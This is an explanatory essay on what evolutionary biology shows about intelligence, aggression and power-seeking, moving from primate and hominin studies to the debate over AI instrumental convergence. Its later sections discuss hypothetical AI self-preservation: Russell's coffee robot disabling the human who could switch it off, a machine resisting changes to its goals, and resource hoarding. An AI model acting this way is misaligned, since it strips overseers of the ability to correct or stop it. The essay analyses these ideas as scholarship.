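# What Earth's Evolutionary History Can and Cannot Show About Intelligence and Conflict

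## What is being claimed, and what one planet's history can show

Earth is the only planet known to have life, and humans are the only species known to have built a technological civilisation. Biologists, astronomers, philosophers and AI researchers use Earth's evolutionary history to predict the behaviour of other intelligent beings, chiefly extraterrestrials and machines more capable than people. Some conclude that such beings would be aggressive or seek power, some expect them to cooperate, and others doubt that one planet's history can settle the question.

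The most familiar version is about aliens. In a 2010 television documentary, the physicist Stephen Hawking compared a visit from extraterrestrials to Columbus's landing in the Americas, reasoning that "we only have to look at ourselves". Heussner (2010), in *Stephen Hawking*, also quoted Ian O'Neill, a space producer for Discovery News, who likewise used humans as his example but saw "an equal chance of meeting a friendly race, like our own". In 2025, the Harvard astrophysicist Avi Loeb suggested that 3I/ATLAS, an object crossing the Solar System, might be technology and might even be hostile. It was a comet, but Taylor (2026), in *'We're not prepared!'*, recounts that Loeb had tried to interest the United Nations in a protocol for responding to such objects.

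With machines, the worry is usually about control. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work behind modern AI, told a conference in August 2025 that smart AI systems would quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and "to get more control" (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*). By 2026 he was also arguing from human ancestry. In a talk reported in *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he traced human tribalism to competition between warring bands of apes, and expected the race between AI companies to produce beings that "aren't nice" to people.

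The economist Scott Sumner has a more hopeful view, that agents become more ethical as they become more intelligent. The blog post *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* splits this into two claims: that entities who cooperate will dominate the world, and that humans will be among those they cooperate with. The post gives the first claim a probability above 90% and expresses much less confidence in the second. Many people seem to hold the hopeful and the fearful view together. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine studies with 3,895 participants, which found that people infer moral qualities from a machine's intelligence. In two of the pilot studies, participants rated an AI system before and after reading that a breakthrough had made it much more intelligent. The second time, they rated it as both more moral and more dangerous.

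### Terms that slide into one another

Intelligence here means the ability to learn, plan and solve problems across many kinds of situation. Brain size is only a rough measure of it. Myers and Everett instead use the word to mean the ability to obtain one's goals. That makes "intelligent creatures tend to get their way" true by definition, so no fact about animals could count for or against it.

Aggression is behaviour that harms or threatens another individual, from mild threats to killing. Research on humans often adds that the perpetrator must believe the act will harm the target, which, as *How to Get the Biggest Slice of the Cake* explains, excludes painful dentistry. *Honor in the Wild*, drawing on the primatologist Richard Wrangham, separates reactive aggression, an emotional response to a perceived threat, from proactive aggression, a purposeful attack in pursuit of a reward. On this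 account, the evolution of self-control reduced reactive aggression in humans and increased their capacity for proactive aggression. Whether humans seem an aggressive species therefore depends on which kind is considered, since strangers can share a crowded train peacefully despite our military history.

Dominance means priority over others in access to resources or decisions, within a group or between species. It often rests on aggression but need not, since subordinates may simply defer or keep away. *Comparative Investigations of Social Context-Dependent Dominance in Captive Chimpanzees* describes an entirely peaceful form in bees, where foragers pass food to nurses and the direction of flow shows which role is privileged. Researchers have made mistakes by ignoring the difference between dominance and aggression. Mid-twentieth-century primatologists measured dominance by access to food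 and success in mating until, as *The centennial of the pecking order* relates, studies showed that aggression, copulation and access to food were often not closely correlated.

Power-seeking is acting to gain resources, options or control, whether as an end or as a means to something else. This broad definition includes a student saving money, which harms nobody, but excludes a cornered animal biting, which is aggressive but not an attempt to gain power.

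West and Griffin (2024), in *Microbial Primer*, define cooperation as behaviour that benefits another individual and that natural selection favours at least partly because of that benefit. Under this definition, elephants do not cooperate with the dung beetles that eat their dung, because natural selection did not favour producing dung for its benefit to beetles. *Connecting and integrating cooperation within and between species* sets this definition beside a looser one, which requires only that individuals act together towards a shared goal. Under either definition, individuals can cooperate in aggression, as when members of a raiding party work together to attack people in the next valley.

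Many arguments from nature go wrong by starting with one of these words and finishing with another. One example is "humans are intelligent and dominate other animals, so intelligent machines would be aggressive". A farmer who clears a forest takes priority over every animal in it without necessarily threatening any of them, so aggression does not follow from dominance. The animals still lose their home, so a machine that merely sought resources could still be a danger. *What Does AI Want?*, by the philosopher Maarten Boudry, criticizes a similar slide in the debate about AI, in which people grant that AI systems have "goals", picture a unified agent with drives like ours, and soon assume that it will be selfish, aggressive and eager to hoard.

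Optimists make the same kind of jump. Air & Space Magazine's *The Science of Aliens, Part I* argues that complex human societies would be impossible without cooperation, and that the same is probably true of technologically advanced aliens. Even if this is right, cooperation among aliens doesn't show how they would treat us, which was Hawking's worry.

### Can, usually, must

Even with the terms defined, "intelligence goes with aggression" could mean that the two can occur together, that they usually do, or that they must. The unit to count here is the lineage, a line of descent such as the one leading to modern humans.

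The human case proves the "can" claim, because people are intelligent and kill one another. It also proves that intelligence can go with cooperation, so at this strength Hawking and O'Neill are both right and their claims are compatible. Hawking's claims varied in strength. He said that intelligent life "might" develop into something we would not want to meet, which one example supports, but also that the outcome of a visit "would be" much like Columbus's landing, which requires much more evidence. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris is more careful. In the abstract of a 2011 talk, *Predicting extraterrestrials*, he calls Earth the best place to start for understanding alien life and says that the idea of dangerous aliens "may well be correct".

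A single case can refute a "must" claim but cannot prove it. One intelligent lineage without aggression would refute the claim that intelligence must bring aggression. An aggressive lineage is consistent with the claim but brings it no closer to proof, because the next lineage might be an exception. Humans are aggressive, so they do not refute this claim, but they do refute the opposite one, that intelligence at any level rules out aggression. People who believe in a necessary link between intelligence and goodness therefore tend to place it at higher levels of intelligence. Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) discusses views on which an AI vastly more intelligent than humans would necessarily have morally adequate goals, for example because intelligence and moral reasoning depend on each other. Human history can neither refute nor support a claim about minds far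 beyond the human level, so such a claim has to be judged by the argument for the link.

*Further thoughts on AI ethics* (2025) tests the link within our own species by considering psychopaths. If they can empathise but mostly do so only when it serves their purposes, then understanding others does not by itself produce concern for them. The test is sensible, but the post takes this description of psychopaths from a chatbot's summary of expert opinion, which is weak support. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) consider three ways intelligence might lead an AI system to treat people well: the system might find good behaviour useful, have a lasting benevolent disposition, or value human welfare for its own sake. They judge each one insufficient, or unlikely to appear unless someone deliberately builds it in.

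The "usually" claim matters most for prediction, but a single case provides almost no evidence about it, and we can calculate how little.

### The arithmetic of one observation

Let *p* be the share of intelligent lineages that are aggressive. Nobody knows *p*, so a reasoner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the values from 0 to 1. The Beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), is a convenient family of priors. Its density is proportional to *p*^(*a*−1) × (1−*p*)^(*b*−1), and its mean is *a*/(*a*+*b*). Roughly, starting with this prior is as if the reasoner had already seen *a* aggressive cases and *b* peaceful ones.

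Now one aggressive lineage turns up. The probability of that observation, for any given *p*, is just *p*, so Bayes' rule multiplies the density by *p*. The result is Beta(*a*+1, *b*), and its mean is

(*a* + 1) / (*a* + *b* + 1).

This mean is also the probability that the next intelligent lineage will be aggressive. Four different starting points give the following:

| Prior | Opinion it expresses | Mean before | Mean after one aggressive case |
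|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | every share is equally likely | 0.50 | 2/3, or 0.67 |
| Beta(1/2, 1/2) | the share is probably near 0 or near 1 | 0.50 | 3/4, or 0.75 |
| Beta(1, 9) | aggression is probably rare | 0.10 | 2/11, or 0.18 |
| Beta(9, 1) | aggression is probably common | 0.90 | 10/11, or 0.91 |

The final estimates depend mostly on the prior. The estimates of the two reasoners with firm opinions start 0.80 apart and are still 0.73 apart after the same observation. The one who thought aggression rare would need to see nine aggressive lineages and no peaceful ones before judging the next more likely than not to be aggressive. The reasoner with the uniform prior, whose estimate is now 2/3, should still leave a one-in-four chance that aggressive lineages are in the minority.

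A Beta prior gives zero probability to the exact hypothesis that *all* intelligent lineages are aggressive, so that hypothesis needs a separate comparison. The chance that our one case is aggressive is 1 if all lineages are and 1/2 if half are, so the observation favours "all" over "half" by only 2 to 1. Someone who began at even odds between the two moves to 2/3 for "all", and someone who gave "all" a 1% chance moves to about 2%. Ten independent aggressive cases would favour "all" by 1,024 to 1, so the strength of the evidence depends heavily on how many independent cases there are.

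Astronomers face the same difficulty with the origin of life. Life appeared on Earth fairly soon after the planet cooled, which people often take as a sign that life starts easily. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, modeled this argument statistically and found that the result depended mainly on the choice of prior. They add that a single case of life that arose independently of ours would be much stronger evidence. For intelligence, Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, proposed a prior that reflects our ignorance of how many conditions intelligence requires. One of the main probabilities in that analysis ranged from 1.4% to 47%, depending on two assumptions.

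The calculation also assumes that we have already decided how to classify humans. If we replace "aggressive" with "cooperative", the uniform prior again gives 2/3. Most intelligent lineages could consistently be expected to be both, but that doesn't help us choose between Hawking and O'Neill.

### Why the one case is hard to count

All known life descends from a single ancestor, which biologists call the last universal common ancestor. Cleland (2019), in *Challenges for a Universal Theory of Life*, describes the "N = 1 problem": everything alive on Earth is one example of life, and nobody can safely generalise from one example to all life everywhere. Common descent also complicates comparisons between species on Earth. Related species share traits they inherited from a common ancestor, so they do not count as separate tests, which biologists call phylogenetic non-independence.

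Convergent evolution partly gets around this. It is the separate evolution of a similar trait in lineages whose common ancestor lacked it. The University of Cambridge's *Map of life predicts ET so where is he* uses the standard example of the camera eye, which octopuses and humans evolved independently. Each separate origin is something like a fresh trial, though every trial so far has taken place on one planet and among relatives.

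A reference class is the set of cases used to estimate the probability of a single case, and the estimate can change with the choice of set. In his "gorilla problem," the AI researcher Stuart Russell groups future AI with humans, as the more intelligent party facing a weaker one. We might come to live at a machine's mercy, as gorillas now live at ours. Boudry's essay *The selfish machine* replies that natural selection shaped humans and gorillas but not the machine, which on that view belongs in another class.

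An observation selection effect is a bias that arises because only some histories produce observers. The arithmetic above treated humanity as a random draw from all intelligent lineages. But if, say, only fierce species lasted long enough to ask the question, every species that asked would find ferocity in its own past, however many gentle species had existed. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) handles this problem by treating the observer's existence as part of the data. It calculates how likely one particular observer, Alice, would be to exist for a given number of planets with life.

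There are four competing views of how intelligence relates to conflict. The first is that the struggle that produces intelligence also produces rivalry and dominance, so intelligent beings will tend to be dangerous to others. The second, which LeCun (2019) argues in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, is that the drive for power comes from an evolved survival instinct that AI lacks. Believers in instrumental convergence reply that the same means, such as survival and resources, are useful for very different goals. The third view is that intelligence grew out of living and working together, so highly intelligent beings are likely to be cooperative. The fourth is that Earth's single history can't support any general claim, because its outcomes depended on accidents that could have gone otherwise, which biologists call contingency.

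## The view that intelligence brings rivalry and dominance

People who expect intelligent beings to be dangerous often start from how intelligence evolved. If the hardest problem our ancestors faced was each other, then abilities such as guessing a rival's intentions and planning several moves ahead evolved for winning contests. Biologists have proposed three mechanisms that link intelligence to conflict: outwitting members of one's own group, arms races between groups, and killing when the attackers face little risk.

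### Outwitting the group

Humphrey (1976), in *The social function of intellect*, assumed that natural selection removes abilities that animals don't need, so he could not see why apes were so clever. Great apes reason impressively in laboratories, but the gorillas he watched for two months in the Virunga mountains had plenty of food, few predators and little to do "but eat, sleep and play". Even fishing for termites with a probe seemed to need little reasoning, because chimpanzees learn it by trial and error or by copying.

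Humphrey argued that the difficult part of an ape's world is other apes. Each individual gains from keeping the group together and also from outmanoeuvring others within it. Humphrey compared this to chess, where each move may draw several replies and a player has to think ahead through the branching possibilities. If a heritable trait makes an animal slightly better at outwitting its companions, and so more successful at leaving offspring, the trait spreads. The average companion then becomes harder to outwit, so a further improvement is an advantage. Humphrey called this feedback a "ratchet" and thought it would probably stop only when social disputes took up more time than the animals could spare.

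In 1988 the psychologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten named this idea the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis. Byrne (2018), in *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective*, gives an example of such cunning. A young monkey wants food that an adult is monopolising, so it screams, and its high-ranking mother drives the adult away, leaving the food to the youngster. Byrne and Nadia Corp later compared rates of deception in 18 primate species. National Geographic's *Machiavellian Monkeys* reports that species with a larger neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, deceived more. The size of the rest of the brain predicted deception much less well, according to the University of St Andrews' *Monkeying around*. These findings fit the hypothesis, but a neocortex that had grown for some other reason might also make a primate better at deception.

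The name "Machiavellian" suggests more treachery than the hypothesis involves. Humphrey thought that the chief role of creative intellect was "to hold society together". Byrne also counts friendship, reconciliation and help for relatives as Machiavellian, provided they ultimately benefit the individual or its kin. McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, conclude that cooperation itself favours deceit, because an animal that helps only helpful companions can be exploited by one that fakes helpfulness. If the hypothesis is right, social life selected for skill at handling mixed motives, of which rivalry is only a part.

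Byrne now thinks it untenable as a complete explanation of animal intelligence. Several monkey species live in larger groups than any ape, yet apes seem to understand other minds better. Technical skill, including tool use and elaborate ways of preparing food, distinguishes apes from monkeys. In statistical comparisons, Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021, *Why big brains?*) found that diet was consistently associated with brain size in primates, though they also found some support for social life as a factor.

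### Arms races between groups

Humphrey's ratchet does not explain why humans became so much more intelligent than chimpanzees, since chimpanzees also have companions to outwit and early human groups were probably no larger than theirs. The biologist Richard Alexander proposed that our ancestors had largely overcome their problems other than competition with one another. Flinn, Geary and Ward developed this argument in *Ecological dominance, social competition, and coalitionary arms races* (2005).

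The argument begins with tools, weapons and flexible ways of finding food, which gave early humans some protection from predators, hunger and bad weather. As those dangers shrank, survival and reproduction came to depend more on dealings with other people, and humans became, in Alexander's phrase, "their own principal hostile force of nature". People competed best as members of a strong coalition, and strong coalitions needed members who could talk, plan and work out what others would do next. Because success was relative, an improvement in one coalition left its neighbours worse off unless they improved too, so the standard kept rising.

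Flinn, Geary and Ward call the starting condition ecological dominance, meaning that pressures from a species' own members matter more to its evolution than pressures from outside. The term has little to do with dominance in the ordinary sense of priority over others. Kudzu, a vine that thrives almost anywhere it is planted, is not ecologically dominant, because outside pressures still shape its evolution the most.

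The argument also needs a reason why this arms race went so far when others stall. Male guppies with larger, brighter tails attract more mates but also more predators, which limits how large and bright the tails become. Hunting parties soon reach a size at which another member adds little. Flinn, Geary and Ward see no comparable limit on alliances, which can keep growing to match other alliances. They add that better organisation helps an alliance with everything else it does.

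As evidence, they cite brain growth in hominins, the group made up of humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. By their figures, the brain grew by more than 250% in less than three million years, with much of the increase in the last 500,000. They also cite unusual human traits, including long childhoods, menopause and alliances of male relatives, and say that the whole model is false if any one component fails. This test is less severe than it sounds, because scientists knew about most of these traits before anyone proposed the model. Several of the traits also fit other explanations. For example, a long childhood would be just as useful for learning to find food as for learning to handle rivals.

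The idea still has supporters. *Runaway Social Selection in Human Evolution* extends Alexander's model to include positive feedbacks other than competitive arms races. *Napoleonic intelligence and the evolution of big brains* describes an attempt to link encounters between rival groups to the evolution of intelligence in other animals.

### When killing is cheap

An arms race explains why groups compete, but they could compete without killing. Fighting is dangerous, and many animals settle disputes with threats. In 1999 Richard Wrangham proposed the imbalance-of-power hypothesis to explain why some species nevertheless kill their neighbours. It holds that such killing requires that the groups are already hostile and that one party is so much stronger that it can attack with almost no risk.

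Simple arithmetic shows why the imbalance matters. Suppose each attacker gains *b* from having a weaker neighbour, perhaps in land or food, and loses *c* if it suffers a serious injury. If the chance of injury is *r*, attacking pays when

*b* > *r* × *c*.

In an even fight *r* might be 1/2, so the gain would have to be more than half as large as the harm from a serious wound. If eight attackers catch one victim alone, *r* might be 1/100, and a gain one-fiftieth as large as the harm would be enough. Chimpanzee communities split into parties of changing size, so a large party will sometimes come across a solitary neighbour.

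Something similar may happen between species. *Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees on gorillas in the wild* (Southern, Deschner and Pika, 2021) reports nine peaceful meetings between chimpanzees and gorillas in Loango National Park, Gabon, from 2014 to 2018, in two of which the animals fed in the same trees. In 2019, parties of 27 chimpanzees twice attacked much smaller groups of gorillas, and an infant gorilla died each time. Both attacks happened at the edge of the chimpanzees' territory, one after a border patrol and the other at the start of what looked like one. The attacks meet the conditions proposed for coalitional killing, although hunting or competition for food could also explain them. The chimpanzees had not become more intelligent since the peaceful meetings, so something in the circumstances must have led to the attacks.

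Wolves also kill members of neighbouring packs, so Wrangham's mechanism doesn't require great intelligence, though intelligence may make an attack easier to organise. *The Evolution of War and its Cognitive Foundations* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1988) observes that far fewer species fight in coalitions than the number living in suitable social conditions would suggest. It attributes this to the mental demands of fighting together, because members of a war party have to share out risks and rewards and deal with anyone who hangs back. A species that can meet these demands can also create an imbalance of power deliberately, by planning an ambush or making weapons that kill from a distance. This is the best reason for thinking that intelligence is a tool of conflict, regardless of why it evolved.

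### Warnings about aliens

In his 2010 warning, Hawking also imagined aliens who had exhausted their home planet and become nomads, "looking to conquer and colonize whatever planets they can reach". Jared Diamond had argued similarly in his 1991 book *The Third Chimpanzee* that, given how people have treated apes and less powerful human societies, we should switch off our radio transmitters if any civilisation is close enough to hear them. The physicist Michio Kaku has argued that intelligent aliens probably had predators among their ancestors, because predators need stealth and planning and tend to be smarter than their prey.

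The predator argument is a weak basis for predicting hostility, because killing for food is different from attacking rivals. A lion that hunts zebras may tolerate other lions. Some intelligent animals, such as elephants and gorillas, eat plants.

Alexander's reasoning applies more readily to other planets. Any species that can build a radio telescope has presumably dealt with its predators and secured its food supply, so its members might have become each other's main problem. But this argument is about rivalry within a species. The winners of such an arms race would be good at both fighting their neighbours and cooperating with their allies, and it is unclear whether they would fight or cooperate with strangers who had never competed with them for anything.

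Columbus's landing is closer to Wrangham's case, in which a stronger party can attack with little risk to itself. A visitor that could cross interstellar space would probably have a huge advantage over us, which makes *r* small, but it would still need something to gain from attacking. Hawking gave his nomads a motive by imagining them short of resources, but nothing in Earth's history shows that interstellar travellers would be.

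### A test of the arms race

The arms-race argument assumes that social competition enlarged the human brain. Correlations between group size and brain size across species can't settle this, since large groups might favour large brains or large brains might make large groups possible. *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) instead uses a mathematical model to find which conditions would produce a human-sized brain in a human-sized body.

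The model follows females through their lives. Each one has brain tissue, reproductive tissue and other body tissue, all of which take energy to grow and maintain. Her brain gives her skills that help her obtain energy, which she can put into more brain, more body or more offspring. A large brain uses a lot of energy, so its skills have to bring in enough to make up for it. She faces four types of challenge, and González-Forero and Gardner searched for the proportions of each that best reproduced the brain and body of an adult woman.

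| Type of challenge | Who faces whom | Share in the best match | Effect of a larger share on brain size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecological | one individual against nature | 60% | larger |
| Cooperative | two individuals against nature | 30% | smaller |
| Competition between individuals | one against one | about 0% | larger or smaller, depending on how quickly the benefits of skill level off |
| Competition between groups | two against two | 10% | usually smaller |

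The model's best match produced an adult brain of 1.28 kg, close to the observed 1.31 kg. The percentages describe the mix of challenges people faced, not how much each contributed to brain growth. Cooperative challenges make up 30% of the mix, yet they reduce brain size in the model because an individual can rely on her partner's skills instead of developing her own. Competition between individuals can produce large brains, but with bodies smaller than ours.

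In the model, arms races occur when groups compete fairly often and cooperation is substantial, but they don't lead to stable, large brains. As rivals become more skilled, energy gets harder to obtain, until an individual does better to stop investing in growth and reproduce early. Brain size then either rises and falls in cycles or collapses. McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, points out that ecological challenges, unlike rivals, don't get harder in response to one's own improvement. For example, a root doesn't get tougher because someone has learned to cook it.

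Hard ecological challenges are not sufficient either. The model produces a human-sized brain only if a young person who already has some skill still gains a good deal from acquiring more. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could have made this possible by giving each generation a store of knowledge to learn from. The model does not represent culture directly, so McElreath regards any link to it as speculative. He adds that some results are sensitive to details such as how skill translates into reproductive success.

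Later work has changed the explanation considerably. The 2018 model calculated only where evolution would end up. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, also simulated the path there and recovered the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species. In this version, selection acts only on the number of mature ovarian follicles, which determines fertility, and not directly on brain size. The brain grows as a by-product because, under demanding ecological conditions and with something like accumulating culture, the genetic changes that increase follicle numbers late in development also tend to enlarge the brain.

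In *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) then compared the simulated histories with fossils. The path to modern humans fitted reasonably well, but the simulated Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis* reached their full brain size much too early, and the brain sizes of two earlier species rose and fell unrealistically. The researchers had chosen the shares of the different challenges to fit adult brain and body sizes, and knew of few data that could check those shares. They describe their answer as "relatively uncertain".

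The model's main limitation as a test of Alexander's hypothesis is that it leaves out deaths in raids. As González-Forero and Gómez-Robles describe it, an individual's chance of survival at each age does not depend on skill, and competition is over energy. The model also includes only females, and its contests between groups pit one pair against another, whereas Alexander's coalitions could keep growing and much of the fighting between human groups has been among men. A model in which the losing side could lose land or be killed might give a different result. González-Forero notes that direct selection for cognitive ability could be added.

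Still, the model produces a long childhood and a large brain without an arms race, which weakens the case that only such a race could have made humans so intelligent. Culture is another possible source of rapid brain growth. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, modelled how learning from others could drive brain expansion. Markov and Markov (2020), in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, found that brain size and culture could each increase the other under varying levels of competition between groups. The speed of human brain growth is therefore poor evidence that warfare caused it.

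### Where intelligence came from and what it does

The claim that conflict produced intelligence is separate from the claim that intelligence produces conflict, though people often combine them. In Newswise's *human brains evolved for social competition*, a news release about the 2005 paper, Geary spoke of the competing interests of other people and added, "And so it remains." His first point is about the past, and the claim that the same is true today needs its own evidence.

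Abilities often serve purposes other than the ones they evolved for. If Humphrey is right, apes use a social intellect to solve laboratory puzzles that have nothing to do with rivals. Conversely, if the human brain grew because it helped people find food, they could still use it to plan a massacre. Human wars happened whether or not competition played a part in enlarging the brain.

Whether intelligence produces conflict depends on how it changes the risks and benefits of attacking. Weapons and planning reduce the attackers' risk. But intelligent victims can post guards, form alliances or take revenge years later, which makes attacking riskier. Both sides may also find that they gain more from trade than from fighting. The three mechanisms don't determine which effect is stronger, and the balance could easily differ between situations.

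Even if conflict produced human intelligence, that gives no reason to expect hostility from minds with a different history, such as a species that became intelligent by foraging or a machine that engineers built. Either could still be dangerous if greater intelligence makes it easy to overpower others, which is the concern behind Russell's comparison between humans and gorillas.

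## The dispute over whether a drive for power comes from ancestry or from having goals

A machine has no ancestors that fought over food or mates, so some researchers conclude that it would not want power unless people gave it that desire. Others reply that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to seek power, because power makes the goal easier to achieve. Both sides talk mostly about AI, but they disagree more generally about whether the human appetite for power is evidence about intelligence or only about primates.

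### Intelligence as a tool

In a 2019 essay in *Scientific American*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They defined intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, so the goal has to come from somewhere else. In animals it came from natural selection, which built instincts for survival and reproduction into even the simplest organisms. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence also helped individuals gain social dominance and so reproduce, which is why we associate intelligence with dominance.

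Zador and LeCun compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal win fights but don't make it want to dominate others. AI systems never went through natural selection, so on this account they have no survival instinct and will serve whatever goals people set.

The psychologist Steven Pinker made much the same case in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He treats intelligence and the urge to dominate as separate traits that happen to be joined in *Homo sapiens* because natural selection, a competitive process, produced our species. In his view, an engineer could build an intelligent system that has no urge to dominate.

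If intelligence and the drive for dominance are separate traits, some animals should have one without the other. Zador and LeCun offer two examples among the most intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in tightly cooperative groups without a clear dominance hierarchy, while males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance. Orangutans live largely alone, and the females do not seek dominance. They conclude that seeking dominance is more closely correlated with testosterone than with intelligence. They add, without giving figures, that the people who seek positions of power are rarely the smartest.

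Comparing the sexes within a species gives better evidence than comparing species. Orangutans and humans differ in thousands of ways, any of which might explain a difference in behaviour. Male and female elephants presumably have similar intelligence, so if only the males regularly fight for dominance, intelligence at that level does not produce the drive by itself. The comparison doesn't establish that testosterone is the cause, because males also gain chances to mate by beating their rivals, and females don't.

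In a 2023 social media post, LeCun wrote that chimpanzees, baboons and wolves live in hierarchical groups and have a drive to dominate, while orangutans are very intelligent but lack that drive because they are not social. He expected humans to remain the "apex species" even after AI surpassed them, because people would design AI systems to be like brilliant employees with no wish to take over.

Orangutans fit this pattern imperfectly. Zador and LeCun themselves wrote that male orangutans occasionally fight for access to females, and a male who drives off a rival has gained dominance over him. But orangutans have no group to rule, so their example supports the narrower claim that an intelligent animal need not want to climb a hierarchy if its ancestors did not live in one. That claim still helps LeCun, because machines have no ancestors that lived in a hierarchy.

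### Power as a means

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would probably protect themselves, preserve their goals, improve their abilities and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "basic drives", meaning that they appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) but thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests an inner urge. For example, most adults fill out a tax return, but people wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do so. They do it because not doing it would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

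Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. A superintelligent machine's only final goal might be to calculate the digits of pi. Bostrom combined this with the instrumental convergence thesis, which is that some things would help an agent achieve a very wide range of final goals in a very wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The machine calculating pi can produce more digits if it keeps running, if nobody changes its goal, and if it has more computers. People could switch it off, and they are also made of matter it could use.

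Bostrom agrees with Zador and LeCun on much of this. He accepts that an artificial mind need not care about food, predators, reputation or its own survival for their own sake. He thinks an alien would probably care about some of these things because it would have evolved. The two sides therefore agree that machines need not inherit animal instincts, but disagree about how much difference the lack of those instincts makes.

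Bostrom also gives cases in which the usual means are not worth pursuing. An agent may deliberately change its own goals, for instance by coming to value keeping its promises for its own sake so that others will trust it. Intelligence also takes resources to maintain. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks efficient technology or faces rivals of similar strength. Bostrom's most alarming predictions concern a single superintelligent agent with no serious opponents, which could expand with little effort.

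### The exchange on Facebook

LeCun posted the essay on Facebook, and several well-known AI researchers argued about it in the comments, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. Stuart Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Under those rules, the best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the human would interfere, even if the robot has no hatred, survival instinct or desire for power.

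A little algebra shows where the others disagreed with him. Let the coffee be worth 1 to the robot. Let *q* be the chance that the human switches it off, *r* the chance that attacking the human makes the robot fail in some other way, and *h* the weight the robot gives to harming someone. Leaving the human alone is worth 1 − *q* on average, and pressing the button is worth 1 − *r* − *h*. The robot presses the button when

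*r* + *h* < *q*.

In Russell's example, *r* and *h* are both zero, so any positive *q* is enough. Zador replied that *r* would be large in reality, because humans would retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. He added that an all-powerful robot wouldn't have to worry about that, but it wouldn't need to kill anyone either, since it could put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that we are also trying to avoid a robot nobody can switch off.

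LeCun's main reply concerned *h*. He wrote that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and compared this to building a car without brakes. Russell answered that people set the wrong objective all the time, and used Facebook as his example. LeCun had mentioned that the company stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, as evidence that people correct bad objectives. Russell took this as evidence that a large company had given a very powerful system the wrong objective.

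LeCun also argued that the robot's interest in surviving would end once it had delivered the coffee. That is true if the robot is certain it has succeeded, but Bostrom had already described a case in which the interest persists. A machine that maximises its chance of having made exactly 32 paperclips could keep checking them forever, and acquire resources to do so, because each check makes success slightly more certain. It would stop only if checking had some drawback or it had something better to do.

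LeCun was confident largely because he thought people could change a machine's objective when problems appeared. He thought this would be easier than changing people, whom we can influence only indirectly, through education and laws. But if Bostrom is right that agents have a reason to keep their current goals, a capable machine might resist the change. Changing the objective would work best on machines too weak to prevent it, or on machines whose goals already included letting people correct them.

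LeCun also argued directly against instrumental convergence, writing that goals adopted as a means to other goals must be much weaker than hardwired ones, because otherwise non-social animals such as orangutans would try to dominate. It is reasonable to test the principle on apes, since it is supposed to apply to any intelligent agent. But it predicts that agents will seek what is useful to them, and an ape that lives mostly alone does seek food and safety but would gain little from ruling other apes. Better evidence against the principle would be an intelligent animal that could easily gain control over something useful, understood this, and did not try.

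The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, in effect the moderator, suggested that the dispute depended on whether people can handle the gap between the goals they intend and the goals machines end up with. He wondered whether LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of success, while Russell was unwilling to take even the remaining risk when human survival was at stake. Alexander Turner, another AI researcher, wrote in his *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that both sides had overlooked the main question, which was how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, given the environment and our beliefs about the agent's goals.

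### Counting the goals that favour power

A small case shows how such a probability might be calculated. An agent has two choices. One leads to outcome A, and the other lets the agent pick later among outcomes B, C and D. We know nothing about what the agent wants, so we draw the value of each outcome independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the four is then equally likely to be the best, so the probability that the second choice includes the best outcome is 3/4. If the second choice offers *n* outcomes, the probability is *n*/(*n* + 1).

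Counting gives the same answer. Four different values, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. The highest value goes to A in 6 of them and to one of the three outcomes reachable through the open choice in the other 18.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved more general results of this kind. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and receives a reward in each one. A reward function, which assigns a reward to every state, represents the agent's goal. They defined the power of a state *s* as

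POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in the current state, and *V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect from that point on. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over a range of possible reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is an agent's average ability to achieve many different goals.

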